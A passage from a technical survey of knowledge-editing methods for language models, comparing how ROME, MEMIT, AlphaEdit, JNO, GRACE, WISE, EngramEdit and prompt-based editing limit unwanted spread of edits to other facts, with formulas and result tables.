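The sum covers only heads that, after the edit, give the subject's last token more weight than any head in the same layer gave it before. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising every head worked less well, probably because some change in attention is harmless or even necessary.

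These are the results on 1,683 facts, using the old-against-new score:

| | Other subjects | Other subjects, edit mentioned first | Subject's other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME with SADR | 80.9% | 49.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 87.2% | 64.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
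| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT with SADR | 83.0% | 45.6% | 35.4% |

When the prompt mentioned the edit first, SADR recovered more than half of the loss on GPT-J and a little under half on Llama 3. It recovered much less of the loss in the subject's other attributes. SADR slightly reduced success on reworded prompts, from 99.6% to 96.4% for ROME on GPT-J and by less than a percentage point for MEMIT on Llama 3.

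The paper's largest headline improvement, 295.8%, is less impressive than it sounds because it starts from a low score. On GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME reduced the score with the edit mentioned first from 58.3% to 8.8%, and SADR raised it to 35.0%.

Excessive attention therefore causes only part of the damage. To answer a question about the Eiffel Tower's colour, the model has to use the tower's vector, and restoring the usual amount of attention doesn't help if that vector no longer contains the colour. SADR also limits attention only on the prompts used for the edit, so attention may still be excessive on other prompts.

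The same layers are responsible for the edit's success. Cao and colleagues measured how much each part of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B contributed to the probability of the new object. After successful edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or in-context editing, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to the increase. The problem is hard to remove partly because the model uses the same mechanism to give the new answer where it belongs and where it doesn't.

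### Do similar gradients predict which facts move?

The formula for overlap covers one matrix. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure that covers the whole model. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how each weight would have to change to make that answer more likely. For two facts x and y, their measure is

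GradSim(x, y) = cosine of the angle between the gradients for x and y

For a single matrix W and a single token, the score for two facts is the similarity of their keys multiplied by the similarity of the output changes required to produce their answers. The score is therefore high only if the keys are similar and the output has to move in similar directions.

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits with ROME and MEMIT, using GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. For facts that should change after an edit, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well they changed. However, the plots contain two clusters, which they think are successful and failed edits. Two clusters can produce a high overall correlation even if the correlation within each one is weak.

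A result in the appendix matters more for locality. Among facts that should stay the same, GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in the answer's probability. Qin and colleagues take this to confirm that the measure applies specifically to wanted changes. But a model's weights don't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, so a general measure of shared storage ought to predict both. GradSim may fail here because it compares the gradients of the original answers, while the damage depends on r, which the editing method chooses to produce the new answer.

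The measure is more useful for explaining why a model gives the edit's new answer to a different question about the same person. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model may also answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The edit's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for "Syria" as an answer to this question than to the gradient for "Arabic". This fits the overlap formula, since the question has the same key as the edit and the wrong answer needs the same change to the output.

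### Edits that distort a whole structure

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that an edit can also distort how many entities are arranged at once in the model's representations.

Nishi and colleagues invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three different circles. They wrote facts giving each entity's neighbours, up to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on these facts recalled at least 93% of them in each circle, and its internal vectors formed a matching ring. They then used ROME to change one fact, replacing the correct neighbour with an entity one to four places away from it.

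The distance made a large difference. Replacing a neighbour with the next entity along reduced accuracy on facts from another circle by only 1.9 points. A replacement two places away reduced it by 66.7 points, and replacements three or four places away by about 75. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

distortion = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

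D and D′ are the tables of distances, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Across a set of edits that corrected the model's mistakes, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905).

A single edit doesn't destroy most of a large language model's knowledge, so the effect must be this large partly because the model tested here is tiny and its facts are tightly connected. Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They made 36 MEMIT edits that gave the model wrong answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. When the wrong answer was further from the right month, the edit distorted the ring formed by the months more, and the model did worse on a general reasoning test.

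Overlap can explain much of this without a separate mechanism. A more distant replacement probably needs a larger r, and a larger r moves every overlapping key further. The experiments don't establish that the distorted ring causes the errors, since a large change to the weights could produce both. They are most useful for predicting that closer replacements will have smaller side effects. For example, changing Jeanne Moreau's birthplace from Paris to Lyon should affect facts about other people less than changing it to Warsaw.

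### Which explanation fits the known cases

The examples that Rosati and colleagues published came from different editing methods, so they needn't have the same cause.

The band is the simplest case. The new line-up appeared in an essay about Barren Earth, the edited subject, so the key was almost the same as in the edit. Fine-tuning also does nothing to preserve the band's other facts. Some of the new names may have followed from the word "Sydney" earlier in the essay, which would have happened even if the edit had not changed what the model stored about the line-up.

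Overlapping keys can't explain why the essay called Groult Guimard's cousin, because IKE adds text to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Either the model's attention to the added text led to the error or, more probably, the model made up the relationship, as it could have done without the edit.

Either overlapping keys or attention could have caused the error about the teacher, d'Inès. Two French actors probably have overlapping keys, which could have led the model to treat d'Inès as Polish from the first mention of his name. Attention could have done so only after the essay mentioned Moreau. Biographies usually give a birthplace near the beginning, before naming any pupils, which slightly favours overlap. But MEMIT affects other subjects badly when the prompt mentions the edit and barely affects them otherwise, which favours attention.

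Overlap better explains why an edited Llama 3 described entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania. The model was continuing ordinary Wikipedia sentences about people other than the edited subjects, so most of the texts probably never mentioned an edited subject. The model had also received ten edits, whose effects could add up.

An experiment could separate the two explanations for the teacher. It would need a model that reliably describes d'Inès as French before a MEMIT edit moves Moreau's birthplace to Poland. The experimenter would then ask where d'Inès was born, with and without an earlier sentence that names Moreau but not Poland, and intervene inside the model as Wang and colleagues did:

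| Test | If keys overlap | If attention carries the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention Moreau | He becomes Polish | He stays French |
| Mention Moreau first | He becomes Polish about as often | He becomes Polish much more often |
| Restore the edited layers' original outputs at his name | He is French again | He stays Polish |
| Block attention to her name | He stays Polish | He is French again |

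A sentence about another actress, whom the edit doesn't concern, would show whether the effect depends on Moreau's name or on any similar name.

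## Limiting the spread by constraining the change to the weights

MEMIT penalises changes to the values of ordinary keys, but this penalty is only one term in a sum, and the term for a difficult edit can outweigh it. Later methods constrain the change to the weights more tightly and differ mainly in what they protect: a random sample of knowledge, the edited subject's other attributes, or neighbouring facts listed separately for each edit.

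### A random sample of knowledge

AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty on ordinary keys and instead restricts the directions in which the matrix may change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the method in *AlphaEdit*, compute the restriction once for each edited layer and reuse it for every edit:

1. Sample 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and put their keys side by side in a matrix K₀.
2. Multiply K₀ by its transpose. The result, K₀K₀ᵀ, is much smaller than K₀ because its size depends only on the length of a key.
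3. Split K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors). Each has a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction.
4. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and collect the rest in a matrix Û.
5. Form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its part in the directions that sampled keys hardly use.

The edit may then change W only by a matrix of the form ΔP. If the sampled keys had no part at all in the remaining directions, PK₀ would be zero and their values would stay exactly as they were:

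(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Within this restriction, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

K and V hold the new keys and their desired values. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, whose values should also stay the same. The last term keeps the change small.

For a first, single edit, the solution shows who is protected. The value of another key k moves by

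r × (kᵀPkₑ) / (1 + kₑᵀPkₑ)

where r is again the intended change to the edited subject's value. Suppose keys have three numbers, every sampled key has 0 as its third number, and Jeanne Moreau's key is (1, 1, 1). P then keeps only the third number. If her teacher's key is (1, 1, 0), his value doesn't move, although the two keys are very similar. If it is (1, 1, 0.5), his value moves half as far as hers. If it is (0, 0, 1), his value moves just as far as hers, even though the keys have less in common.

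The guarantee covers the teacher, even if he isn't in the sample, but only if his key is a combination of the directions found in the sampled keys.

In a real model, the guarantee is only approximate. The 100,000 sampled keys would normally use all 16,384 dimensions of GPT-J's keys at least slightly, which is why the method needs a cut-off. The edited subject's key is an ordinary key, so most of it probably lies in the forbidden directions. If only 1% of its squared length remains after projection, the change to the matrix must be at least ten times as large as an unrestricted one to move the value equally far. The value for any other key with an unusually large part in the allowed directions will then also change a lot.

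Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in successive batches of 100. These are the old-against-new scores on the neighbourhood prompts:

| | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.5% | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| MEMIT | 51.6% | 63.6% | 60.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% | 75.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every model but still lost between 8 and 22 points. The proof that it preserves knowledge covers the sampled keys, and many of the neighbours' keys evidently fall partly outside the space those keys define.

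The comparison on Llama 3 also favors AlphaEdit because MEMIT had largely broken the model by then. Only 66% of MEMIT's edits succeeded, compared with 99% of AlphaEdit's. When Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in a single batch instead, 97.4% of MEMIT's edits succeeded and 95.6% of AlphaEdit's did. In that test, AlphaEdit's KL divergence on CounterFact was higher than MEMIT's (0.63 against 0.43). The gap was wider on zsRE (0.92 against 0.59), and the extra drift didn't bring more successful edits.

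Liu and colleagues attribute the drift to the approximate projection. Another likely reason is that MEMIT's penalty grows with how heavily ordinary keys use a direction, while AlphaEdit treats all directions below its cut-off alike. The evidence therefore favours AlphaEdit for long runs of successive edits, but it doesn't show that AlphaEdit better limits the spread of a small number of edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests with the published code and got nearly the same locality scores. It then extended the tests to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, edit success and locality had both fallen to about 50% on all four models tested. Each score compares the probabilities of two objects, so guessing would give about 50%.

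Part of the collapse may not be real, because by 10,000 edits GPT-J's edit success had risen back to 97.8% and its locality to 62.2%. The later success rate appears to cover all 10,000 edits, including the first 5,000, and further editing is unlikely to have restored thousands of lost facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The other three models recovered less or not at all.

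Results on newer models varied. After 2,000 edits, Qwen 2.5 3B lost only 4 points of locality, while Gemma 2 2B lost 31, even though fewer than half of its edits succeeded. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the token's vector, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this distorts the edit. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but that model scored close to 50% before any edit, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

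They also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, a problem the locality scores hadn't shown. Fixing a fault in the code that generated the text didn't solve it, and they couldn't determine whether the cause was the rest of the code or the editing itself.

### The subject's other attributes

AlphaEdit can't protect other facts about Moreau from an edit to her birthplace, because questions about those facts use nearly the same key as the edit. If her key lay entirely in the protected space, the edit would leave those facts unchanged, but it would also fail to change her birthplace.

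Only the choice of the new value can protect these facts. DiKE, a method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, tries to isolate the part of the subject's representation tied to the edited relation and change only that part. Ideally, Moreau's new value would encode Poland as her birthplace and preserve her profession. This can work only to the extent that the model represents the two attributes separately. Birthplace and nationality are probably harder to separate than birthplace and profession.

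### Neighbouring facts listed for each edit

A more explicit approach is to list, before making an edit, which facts should change and which should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues propose one such method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. If an edit changes the US president, for example, the First Lady should change too, but facts such as the country's capital should not.

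They first used such lists to measure five existing methods. If A is the set of facts that should change and B the set that should stay,

positive ripple rate = (1/|A|) Σ [f′(q) = new object]

negative ripple rate = (1/|B|) Σ [f(q) = old object and f′(q) ≠ old object]

Again, f and f′ are the model before and after the edit. The first rate is the share of wanted changes that happen. The second, the negative rate, is the share of protected facts that the model had right before the edit and wrong afterwards. Because B can include facts that the model never knew, the negative rate may understate the share of known facts that the model gets wrong after an edit.

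Each method made only the main edit, using edits from RippleEdits on GPT-J:

| | Positive ripple rate | Negative ripple rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, the edits damaged about two-thirds of the protected facts. AlphaEdit had the worst negative rate, which is unsurprising if most of these facts share the edited subject. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to include related facts in the edit, produced the most wanted changes and the least damage, so a method can produce more wanted changes without doing more damage.

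### What predicted the damage

Huang and colleagues calculated three properties of each edit's neighbourhood in the unedited model. For each property, they divided the edits into three equal groups by its value and compared the groups' ripple rates.

The clearest predictor of damage was how tightly the protected facts' keys clustered. Damage also rose as those keys came closer to the edited key, as the overlap formula predicts. The third property, gradient similarity, was only weakly related to damage, although for most methods higher similarity was associated with more wanted changes. Qin and colleagues had found much the same with GradSim.

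These are correlations, and the clustering result is hard to interpret because some of the variation may only reflect whether the prompts put the subject or the relation first.

Wanted changes were most common when the keys were moderately close to the edited one, and less common when they were very close. Facts with close keys but different new answers probably compete, as two edits to one subject do.

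### How JNO plans an edit

JNO chooses values for the main edit and all its entailed changes together, before it alters any weights. It looks for the values vᵢ that minimise

Σ −log P(new objectᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum makes the new answers probable. The second keeps each value close to its current one. Here dᵢ is the highest absolute cosine similarity between key kᵢ and the key of any protected fact, so a change more likely to disturb a protected fact carries a larger penalty. The third sum runs over pairs of facts that should change. The weight sᵢⱼ is roughly one over the squared distance between their keys, so facts with similar keys get similar values. The standard settings are α = 1.2 and β = 0.9.

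A gate then rejects the edit if the planned value for the main fact gives the new answer a loss above 1.4 (an average probability below about 25% per token). It also rejects the edit if more than one entailed change fails the same test. Otherwise, JNO writes the planned values into the model with AlphaEdit's projection.

The gate rejects edits whose new answers are hard to produce, on the assumption that such edits are risky. It doesn't check whether the protected facts would survive. On Llama 3 8B it rejected 31 of 839 edits, and it rejected edits to place of death, gender and citizenship about twice as often as average.

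### Results and the missing relatives

These are the scores after all 839 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits, made in successive batches of 10 on Llama 3 8B:

| | Edit success | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| JNO without the gate | 98.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

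JNO kept far more of the subject's other facts than either older method. Refused edits count as failures in its edit success score, but they help its locality score because they leave the protected facts unchanged. Refusals can't explain most of the locality gain, though. JNO was already well ahead without the gate that refuses edits, and adding an equally strict gate to MEMIT raised its relation specificity only to 45.7%.

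Most of the protection came from the penalty on large changes. Without it, JNO's relation specificity fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. Adding the listed facts to the edit as extra targets helped much less. With MEMIT writing the weights, relation specificity was 43.8% for the main edit alone and 46.5% when MEMIT also rewrote both lists. With the same lists and JNO's planning, it was 69.2%.

The penalty uses the list of protected facts only crudely. The answers to those facts don't appear in the objective, and their keys matter only through dᵢ. Since dᵢ can't exceed 1, a protected fact can at most double the penalty. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30% of the listed facts with facts from other edits' lists, relation specificity was still 63.9%. JNO may work largely by making all its changes smaller, whichever facts are on the list.

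This matters for people connected to the edited subject, because none of the examples here protects a fact about a teacher, spouse or colleague. In the worked example, every protected fact is about the United States, the subject of the edit. The published case studies also protect facts about the edited subject. In one, which changed the basketball player LeBron James's current team, the protected facts were his nationality and the team that drafted him. ROME and MEMIT both changed the drafting team to the Los Angeles Lakers, his new team in the edit, while JNO kept the Cleveland Cavaliers.

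Adding Denis d'Inès to the list of protected facts would probably not protect him from an edit to Moreau's birthplace. The penalty on an edit depends only on the protected key closest to the edited one. If the list already contains Moreau's profession, that key is almost certainly closer than d'Inès's, so adding him would not change the penalty. Protecting him would require a separate penalty term for each listed fact, or a projection that includes his key.

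The best evidence on other entities comes from a smaller test with CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. After 200 edits to Llama 3 8B, the KL divergence was 0.32 for JNO, 0.43 for MEMIT and 0.62 for AlphaEdit. JNO left the most probable next token unchanged on 83.6% of the prompts, compared with 77.4% for MEMIT. The improvement is much smaller than the one for the subject's own facts.

### Writing entailed changes as further edits

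JNO uses ChainEdit's rules to list the facts that should change. To find these rules, Dong and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples of each relation from Wikidata and looked for other paths that often connect the same two entities. This gave 3,120 candidate rules for the language model to evaluate.

When an edit changes a person's father, ChainEdit applies the rule that the new father's spouse becomes the new mother. It prompts the model for the spouse's name, then writes the answer into the weights in the same batch as the original edit.

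Each further edit could spread in its own right. On the other hand, it might prevent damage by telling the model more exactly what should change. Dong and colleagues tested single edits from RippleEdits with and without these additions. Relation specificity changed as follows:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 38.0% → 41.9% | 40.6% → 41.1% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 40.1% → 39.6% | 38.6% → 35.8% |
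| Fine-tuning | 39.8% → 60.2% | 42.6% → 36.3% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 45.6% → 48.2% | 29.1% → 33.6% |

The score rose in five cases and fell in three. Preservation, a check on the other correct answers to the edited question, rose in the same five cases and fell in the same three.

The largest rise, for fine-tuning on Llama 3, is doubtful because the published scores for fine-tuning without ChainEdit may be a mistaken near-copy of those for MEMIT-Merge. The two sets of scores are within 0.3 points of each other on all six measures, including one on which fine-tuning otherwise scored far higher. The other changes range from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 4.5, with no consistent direction.

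Huang and colleagues' comparison with MEMIT supports the same conclusion. Adding only the entailed changes lowered relation specificity from 43.8% to 43.2% but raised preservation from 37.9% to 43.5%. Writing entailed changes therefore does not reliably increase or reduce unwanted spread to the subject's other facts.

The additions produce more of the wanted changes. With MEMIT on Llama 3, they raised logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%, although success on the main edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute that fall to MEMIT's difficulty with several edits to one subject, and with MEMIT-Merge success was 98.2%. But the size of the gain depends on the scoring. Huang and colleagues report 58.5% for the main edit alone on the same benchmark, also with MEMIT and Llama 3 8B, so absolute scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

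Neither comparison covers the people added by the extra edits. Some of ChainEdit's rules reverse a relation, so making Marek the father of Anna can also trigger an edit that makes Anna a child of Marek. Marek is then an edited subject too, and his profession, birthplace and marriage are at risk of the same kind of damage as Anna's facts. RippleEdits' locality questions are about Anna, so they would miss damage to Marek's facts. A complete test would choose new protected facts for every subject the edits reach.

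## Limiting the spread by keeping the edit outside the weights

An edit that leaves the original weights alone can't disturb the values stored in them. Several methods therefore store the edit separately and test each question to see whether the edit applies. If f is the original model and h is whatever produces the new answer, the edited system is

f′(q) = h(q) if the gate opens for question q, and f(q) otherwise

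A gate tests whether each question falls within the edit's scope. While the gate is shut, the model's output probabilities are the same as before the edit. Locality therefore depends on how rarely the gate opens for questions outside that scope, but the gate must also open for rewordings of the edited question.

Suppose the edit changes Jeanne Moreau's country of birth to Poland, and a user asks which country Denis d'Inès was born in. This question differs from the edited one only in the name, so it is hard for any gate to distinguish the two.

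### SERAC: a classifier compares the question with each edit

SERAC, a method by Mitchell and colleagues, has a list of edits stored as text, a scope classifier and a small side model. The classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, the side model answers the question using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

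If the classifier gives the question about d'Inès a score of 0.3, the answer is still that he is French. At 0.6, the question goes to a model trained to apply edits, which will probably answer "Poland".

Mitchell and colleagues tested the classifier and the side model separately, using a 770-million-parameter question-answering model. The classifier correctly rejected 99.6% of easy questions outside the scope and 96.7% of hard ones, which closely resembled the edit. The side model answered only 12% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones correctly, so a question sent to it by mistake usually gets a wrong answer. The classifier also missed 14.5% of the hard questions inside the scope. On a fact-checking task, it wrongly treated 29% of the hard claims outside the scope as inside it.

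### GRACE: a radius around a stored key

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, replaced the classifier with a distance threshold. GRACE adds a list to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, which is the vector that entered the layer at the end of the edited question, a value, which is a vector trained to produce the new answer, and a radius. For a new question, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output at the question's last token with the stored value. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

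Here is what two radii would do, with invented distances from the stored key:

| Question | Distance | Right answer | Radius 5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which country was Jeanne Moreau born? | 0 | Poland | Poland | Poland |
| What is Jeanne Moreau's country of birth? | 3 | Poland | Poland | France |
| In which country was Denis d'Inès born? | 4 | France | Poland | France |

With a radius of 5, the model wrongly says the teacher is Polish, and with a radius of 2, the edit no longer applies when the question is reworded. A radius of 3.5 would work for these distances. But if the teacher's question were 3 away and the reworded one 4, no radius would give all three right answers. That is quite possible, since the teacher's question shares nearly all its words with the edit.

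*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) found this problem in CodeLlama, a code-generating model. The distances from an edited request to its rewordings overlapped so heavily with the distances to unrelated requests that no fixed radius could separate rewordings from unrelated requests.

GRACE also shrinks the radii when a new edit with a different answer lands near a stored key, setting each key's radius to half the distance between them. If the next edit moves another actor's birth to Spain and its key is 2 away from Moreau's, both radii become 1, and the reworded question about Moreau falls outside her key's radius, so GRACE no longer applies the edit to it. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made a series of GRACE edits to Llama 2 7B and found that the radii shrank exponentially. Every starting radius they tried, from 1 to 500, led to high locality but poor results on reworded questions.

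### WISE: an edited copy of one matrix

WISE copies the feed-forward matrix W of one late layer and makes all its edits to the copy, W′. For each key k, it calculates how far the edits would move the value:

activation = ‖W′k − Wk‖

WISE keeps a layer's original weights, W, and stores edits in a copy, W′. For each question, it computes an activation that measures how far the layer's output would move if W′ replaced W. If the activation exceeds a threshold, the layer uses W′, and otherwise it uses W. The same kind of movement damages other facts after a ROME edit. Training pushes the activation above 20 for edited questions and below 5 for unrelated ones.

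Suppose the threshold is 20. If the edits would move d'Inès's value by 4, the layer uses the original matrix and his value doesn't move. If they would move it by 25, the layer uses the copy and his value moves by the full 25. WISE therefore prevents small unwanted changes but not large ones. It also sets the threshold at the lowest activation recorded for any edit, so one weakly activated edit makes the layer more likely to use the copy for any question.

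The gate makes some edits fail. When Wang and colleagues left out the training terms that separate edited from unrelated questions, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 72%, but edit success rose from 77% to 84%.

### A gate that rarely opens

These scores, from the same study, are for Llama 2 7B after 1,000 zsRE edits. DEFER is a version of SERAC that Hartvigsen and colleagues adapted to edits arriving one at a time.

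| | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| DEFER | 3% | 3% | 74% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| MEMIT, in one batch | 69% | 65% | 62% |

GRACE has perfect locality, but it rarely gives the new answer unless the prompt uses the exact wording of the edit. An editor's locality can evidently rise because its edits stop working. DEFER's locality rose from 27% after 100 edits, when 20% of its edits worked, to 74% after 1,000 edits, when almost none did.

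Hartvigsen and colleagues reported that after 1,000 edits to a small T5 model, DEFER scored 0.72 on the model's original test questions and 0.31 on the edits, the same scores as the unedited model. GRACE scored 0.69 and 0.96, so its trouble with rewording depends partly on the model. This trouble also appears in models for code. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that successive GRACE edits to CodeLlama lowered the generalisation score by 0.48 and specificity by only 0.08.

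WISE seems to avoid the trade-off in the table, but not in Liu and colleagues' CounterFact test, where only 18% of its edits succeeded.

The locality questions behind these scores are unrelated trivia, and GRACE's results suggest they can miss real errors. After a single edit, GRACE scored 36% on the reworded question, the same as the unedited model's score on zsRE, as expected if the gate had stayed shut. Wang and colleagues blame the shrinking radii for the later fall to 8%. But a shut gate would have left the score near 36%, so some reworded questions probably opened the gate for the wrong edit. A question about d'Inès looks much more like those reworded questions than like the trivia.

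### EngramEdit: edits attached to short runs of tokens

Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a separate memory of vectors for n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. At each position in the text, the model looks up the n-grams that end there and adds their vectors to its input or to a layer's calculations. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this memory for editing in *EngramEdit*. They tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram vectors.

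EngramEdit finds the n-grams of two, three and four tokens that end at the last token of the subject's name, both in the edit prompt and in four rewordings that the model writes. It stores an added vector for each n-gram and leaves everything else fixed. The model adds the vector only when those exact tokens occur. These vectors are also learned parameters, so the edit is still part of the model, although it is outside the transformer's weights.

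To choose the added vectors, EngramEdit minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A marks the n-grams that occur in one wording, and the same row of B holds the change that would produce the new answer. The rows of U are the added vectors uⱼ. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common n-grams, because more unrelated texts contain them.

After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits, the scores were:

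| | Edit prompts | Reworded prompts | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| MoEEdit (a locate-then-edit method) | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |

This is the best combination of edit success and locality among the methods in this section, and it comes from a much larger model than most studies use. N-gram length trades edit success against locality, much as GRACE's radius does. With four-token n-grams alone, the neighbourhood score was 87.4% but only 68.9% of edits succeeded. When Cai and colleagues also changed the vectors for single tokens, 99.0% of edits succeeded but the neighbourhood score fell to 74.6%.

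The generated rewordings do the most to ease the trade-off. They raised success on new rewordings from 75.0% to 97.0% and lowered the neighbourhood score by only 0.4 points. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote facts into n-gram memory in just one wording, and the model then answered half of 20 reworded questions, mostly those that ended in the same tokens as the original wording.

A question about d'Inès doesn't contain the end of Moreau's name, so the edit to Moreau should stay inactive until the text mentions her. Edits are more likely to spread between relatives with the same surname. If a tokenizer splits the surname into two or more tokens, the last two form an n-gram that everyone with that surname shares. An edit to Ramon Magsaysay could therefore affect what the model says about his whole family, though the penalty on common n-grams might weaken this effect.

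The CounterFact results show that shared n-grams matter, though they don't cover relatives separately. Of the 17,534 neighbourhood prompts that passed before the edits, 567 failed afterwards, and 92% of those 567 contained at least one edited n-gram. In 80% of the failures, the only edited n-grams came from edits other than the one paired with the prompt, so a test that checked each edit only against its own neighbours would have missed most of the damage.

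### How a rising locality score can hide damage

On zsRE, EngramEdit seems to have the worst locality of the methods in the next table. The score there is plain accuracy on unrelated questions, so answers gained cancel out answers lost. Cai and colleagues counted both after 2,000 edits:

| | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit | 5.25% | 0.92% | −4.3 points |
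| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.62% | 4.84% | +4.2 points |
| MoEEdit | 2.30% | 5.14% | +2.8 points |
| UnKE (refits a whole layer) | 2.95% | 11.26% | +8.3 points |

UnKE's accuracy score rose by more than eight points, even though the edits broke about 7% of the predictions that had been right. Under the definition of locality, corrections are violations too. Edits with UnKE turned 14.2% of predictions from right to wrong or the reverse, compared with 6.2% for EngramEdit. These totals are too low because they leave out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. The test checks answers token by token, so the percentages refer to predicted tokens, not whole answers.

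EngramEdit broke more correct answers than any other method in the table, about one in eight of those the model gave before editing. Cai and colleagues say unrelated knowledge is largely preserved, which is fair for CounterFact but generous for zsRE. Constrained fine-tuning broke the fewest, but it scored only 58% on the edited questions, compared with 97% for EngramEdit and 37% for the unedited model.

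### Putting the edit in the prompt

In-context editing changes no parameters. In the tests described earlier, IKE barely affected essays about related entities, and a simpler prompt usually preserved more of a subject's other facts than ROME did.

With thousands of edits, a retriever has to pick which ones to put in the prompt. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) turn every edit into a vector and fetch the one most similar to the question. They pass the edit and the question to a model that they have trained to reason from edits step by step. The procedure they describe sets no minimum similarity, so a question about d'Inès could arrive with Moreau's Polish birth attached, and locality would depend on the model ignoring it. Fu and colleagues report 93% on neighbourhood prompts with 20,000 to 30,000 edits, so a model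 with suitable training can usually ignore an irrelevant edit.

A model without that training is easier to mislead. The CounterFact+ prompts are in effect in-context edits that put a false statement about one person before a question about another, and they lowered the unedited GPT-J's score by 20 points. The same could happen with related people. The statement "Jeanne Moreau was born in Poland" could make the model more likely to answer "Poland" to the next question about a birthplace, which may well be about her teacher's.

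The opposite failure is that the edit doesn't change the answers it should. Mitchell and colleagues tried SERAC's classifier without the side model, passing the selected edit to the original model as a prompt. On the harder question set, edit success fell from 91% to 28%, while the share of changed answers outside the scope stayed just under 3%. On a task that changed a chatbot's opinions, the prompted model changed nothing outside the scope, but its edits succeeded no more often than chance. These were small models from before 2022. Stronger models can reject a false edit because it conflicts with what they learned in training, as GPT-4 sometimes did in the long-text study.

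Retrieval can also go wrong before the model reads anything. Chan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyperPatch* that splitting an event into triples separates facts that belong together. For example, after an update to Cristiano Ronaldo's profile, a retriever may still combine him with the Premier League because their vectors are close, and the model then answers wrongly even though the store was updated correctly. Chan and colleagues keep each event whole, which improved answers to questions that need several facts. Their main results don't cover facts that should stay the same.

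### Training on documents that assume the fact

Training on synthetic documents has nearly the opposite aim, which is to spread a new fact widely so that the model treats it as part of the world and not just as the answer to one question. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and commentary that treat the fact as true, and the developer then changes the target model's weights by fine-tuning it on these documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for its standard version.

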